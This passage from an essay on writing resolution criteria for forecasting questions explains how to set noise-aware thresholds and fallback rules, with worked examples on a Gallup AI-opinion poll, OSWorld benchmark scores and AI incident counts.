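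When the rules are unclear, forecasters end up predicting how the resolver will interpret them. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on Iran whose price fell to nearly zero because traders agreed that the rescue operation for an F-15E aircraft didn't meet the criteria. The market resolved YES, so those who had bet on NO lost. A statistical test of trading skill would class them as unskilled, although they had responded sensibly to public information about an unclear rule.

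A reasonable compromise is for the resolver to use the question's intent to choose between readings when the wording is unclear, but never to override clear wording. One sentence in the criteria stating what the question is meant to find out is enough for this. It won't settle every case, because people also disagree about which wordings are clear.

Neither approach helps with noise. When a poll comes in one point over the threshold, the wording is clear and nobody disputes what the pollster published. A resolver who annulled the question because the rise was probably luck would be changing the rules after people had forecast. A low dispute rate is therefore weak evidence that a question resolves on real change. Mahrous found the lowest dispute rate, 0.08%, among markets that resolve on an automatic price feed, and a rate of 1.01% where no source was identifiable, but traders rarely challenge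 a number even when it reflects noise. A writer who wants a question to resolve on real change has to build that requirement into the rules before the question opens.

### A procedure

1. **Name the exact item and source.** The criteria should identify the publisher, the study, the wording or test version, the population and the release. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excludes a market on AI rankings from its tests of a betting program, because Arena, Artificial Analysis and other rankings can disagree on a given day and the market's operator had discretion over which to use.
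2. **Estimate the total noise.** For a poll this means sampling error in both readings, the design effect and some drift in the other errors. For a benchmark it means the number of tasks, variation between runs and differences in set-up. For a count it means the square root of the count, enlarged for events that come in bursts.
3. **Pick the smallest change that matters.** The writer should do this before looking at what the source can detect, by asking which result would change somebody's mind.
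4. **Compute both error rates.** Put the threshold about two standard errors of the change from the baseline, or further for a poll if the earlier rule of two stated margins requires it. Then work out how often a change of the size from step 3 would fall short. If the answer is more than about one time in five, the writer should average more readings, extend the period or ask for the number itself.
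5. **Write the fallback rules.** The table below gives defaults.
6. **Rehearse the criteria on past data.** The writer applies the rules to several earlier years and checks whether each answer matches what a sensible person would conclude. A second person should do it too, without help. FutureSearch suggests a similar check with AI forecasters: if their reasoning is mostly about what the question means, the criteria are too loose.

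| Problem | Default rule | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The method changes | Use the old-method figure if the source still publishes one, otherwise annul | The Census Bureau's new wording on AI use |
| The release doesn't appear | Annul after a named date, or use a named substitute adjusted for its usual gap | The end of Gallup's approval ratings |
| The source rounds | Use the published digits, and give a value for any symbol | The asterisk in Gallup's table |
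| The source revises | Use the figure shown on a named day | Epoch AI's correction to the OSWorld score |
| The result equals the threshold | Write "at least" or "more than", and check it against the headline | The two readings of 13% in Manifold's 2026 question |

The second rule matters even on a platform with good general policies. If a source disappears or becomes inadequate, Metaculus staff will try to replace it with a functional equivalent unless the question rules that out. This is sensible for an official statistic, but a replacement poll brings its own house effect, which can be larger than the change the question asks about. Metaculus' FAQ suggests wording that overrides the policy, such as a statement that the question resolves as ambiguous if the source is no longer available.

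The procedure also has to be quick enough for the resolver to carry out. Under its guidelines, Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. A resolver can easily average four polls in that time but can't rerun a benchmark.

### Three questions rewritten

The table applies the procedure to a poll, a benchmark and a count. All three examples use a threshold, because that design needs the calculation most.

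| | Poll | Benchmark | Incident count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39% (Gallup, 2026) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0; assumed still the record) | 450 incidents dated 2026 (assumed) |
| Main source of noise | Margin of ±2.7 points per poll (inferred from 2025) | 400 tasks, two models disagree on 15% of them (both assumed) | Variance 3.9 times the count (from four quarterly totals; assumed to hold for years) |
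| Other error | 1.5 points of drift (assumed to carry over from election polls) | ±3 points for set-up (assumed) | None included |
| Standard error of the change | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 59 incidents |
| Smallest change that matters | 8 points (assumed) | 10 points (assumed) | 40%, to 630 (assumed) |
| Threshold | 45% | 80% | 570 |
| Chance crossing if nothing changed | 1% | 1%, with ten new models (assumed) | 2% |
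| Chance of missing the smallest change that matters | 16% | 15% | 18% |

**The poll.** *Will at least 45% of American adults answer "more harm than good" in the 2027 Bentley-Gallup survey?* The baseline is 39%, and twice the stated margin is 5.4 points, so the first whole percentage that qualifies is 45%. Because Gallup rounds, 45% can mean anything from 44.5% up, and the error rates in the table allow for that. The fine print would read roughly as follows:

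- The question concerns the item with three answers ("more good than harm", "equal amounts", "more harm than good") and the result for all adults.
- It resolves on the first report that Gallup or Bentley University publishes by December 31, 2027. If neither publishes one, it is annulled.
- If Gallup changes the wording, the answers or the way of interviewing, the question resolves on a figure from the old method if Gallup publishes one, and is otherwise annulled.
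- A published 45% means YES. Corrections count if Gallup makes them within 30 days.
- Forecasting closes on April 30, 2027, before interviews are likely to start, given that the 2025 ones began on May 5.

Question writers can test a threshold on Gallup's earlier results. The "more harm" share was 40% in 2023, 31% in both 2024 and 2025, and 39% in 2026. A rule that required a six-point rise in a year would have given NO in 2024, NO in 2025 and YES in 2026, when the only rise was clearly larger than the noise.

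One benchmark question is *Will any AI model score at least 80% on OSWorld 2.0 by December 31, 2027?* The answer depends on the best score among many models, so a threshold of 75%, five points above the record, would be too low. Ten equally good models would have a 13% chance of producing a false YES at 75%, compared with about 1% at 80%.

The resolution rules have to specify the conditions that can change a score without a better model. They would accept scores from OSWorld's maintainers or from a model's developer, provided the model had one attempt at each task and was tested with the maintainers' standard software on the task set as it stood on January 1, 2027. If a developer reports several runs, the average counts. If the maintainers repair tasks during the year, only scores on the original set count, and if nobody publishes a new score on that set, the question is annulled. A score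 of exactly 80.0% resolves the question as YES.

Epoch AI's correction to the older OSWorld score added 6.3 points. A correction of that size would have used up all but 1.1 points of the 7.4-point margin here.

A time-horizon question works the same way if the writer counts in doublings. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the newer version of its test ran from about 3 to 12 hours, which is two doublings. If two models have intervals this wide and their errors are independent, the margin on the comparison is 1.4 doublings, so a new record would have to be about 2.7 times the old one to exceed it. That is roughly six months of progress at the recent rate METR has measured. The margin is cautious because both models attempt the same tasks, so their errors are not fully independent.

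A question about incident counts could read, *Will the AI Incident Database list at least 570 incidents dated 2027 on March 1, 2028?* The writer would post it in March 2027 and take the baseline, the number of incidents dated 2026, from a copy of the database downloaded on March 1, 2027, so that both years have had two months to collect late reports. The threshold of 570 assumes a baseline of 450 and would change if the copy showed a different count. For a count of 300, two standard errors are about 95 incidents, so the threshold would be 395.

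The resolver would count incidents, not reports, and use the date in the database. Entries with no date or an obvious placeholder date wouldn't count. If the database were offline on March 1, the resolver would use the first copy available within 60 days, or annul the question if there was none. The resolver would also annul the question if the editors announced a new definition of an incident during 2027. Incidents added after the download wouldn't affect the result.

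The rehearsal turns out differently for this question than for the poll. Stanford's totals rose by 56% in 2024 and by 55% in 2025, so a rule that required a rise of about 27% would have resolved YES both times. Forecasters would probably start well above 50%, and noise would rarely decide the answer. But the total could pass the threshold because there was more harm or because the editors searched more. To tell these apart, a question writer needs a source that companies must report to and some measure of use, such as California's collision reports divided by miles driven.
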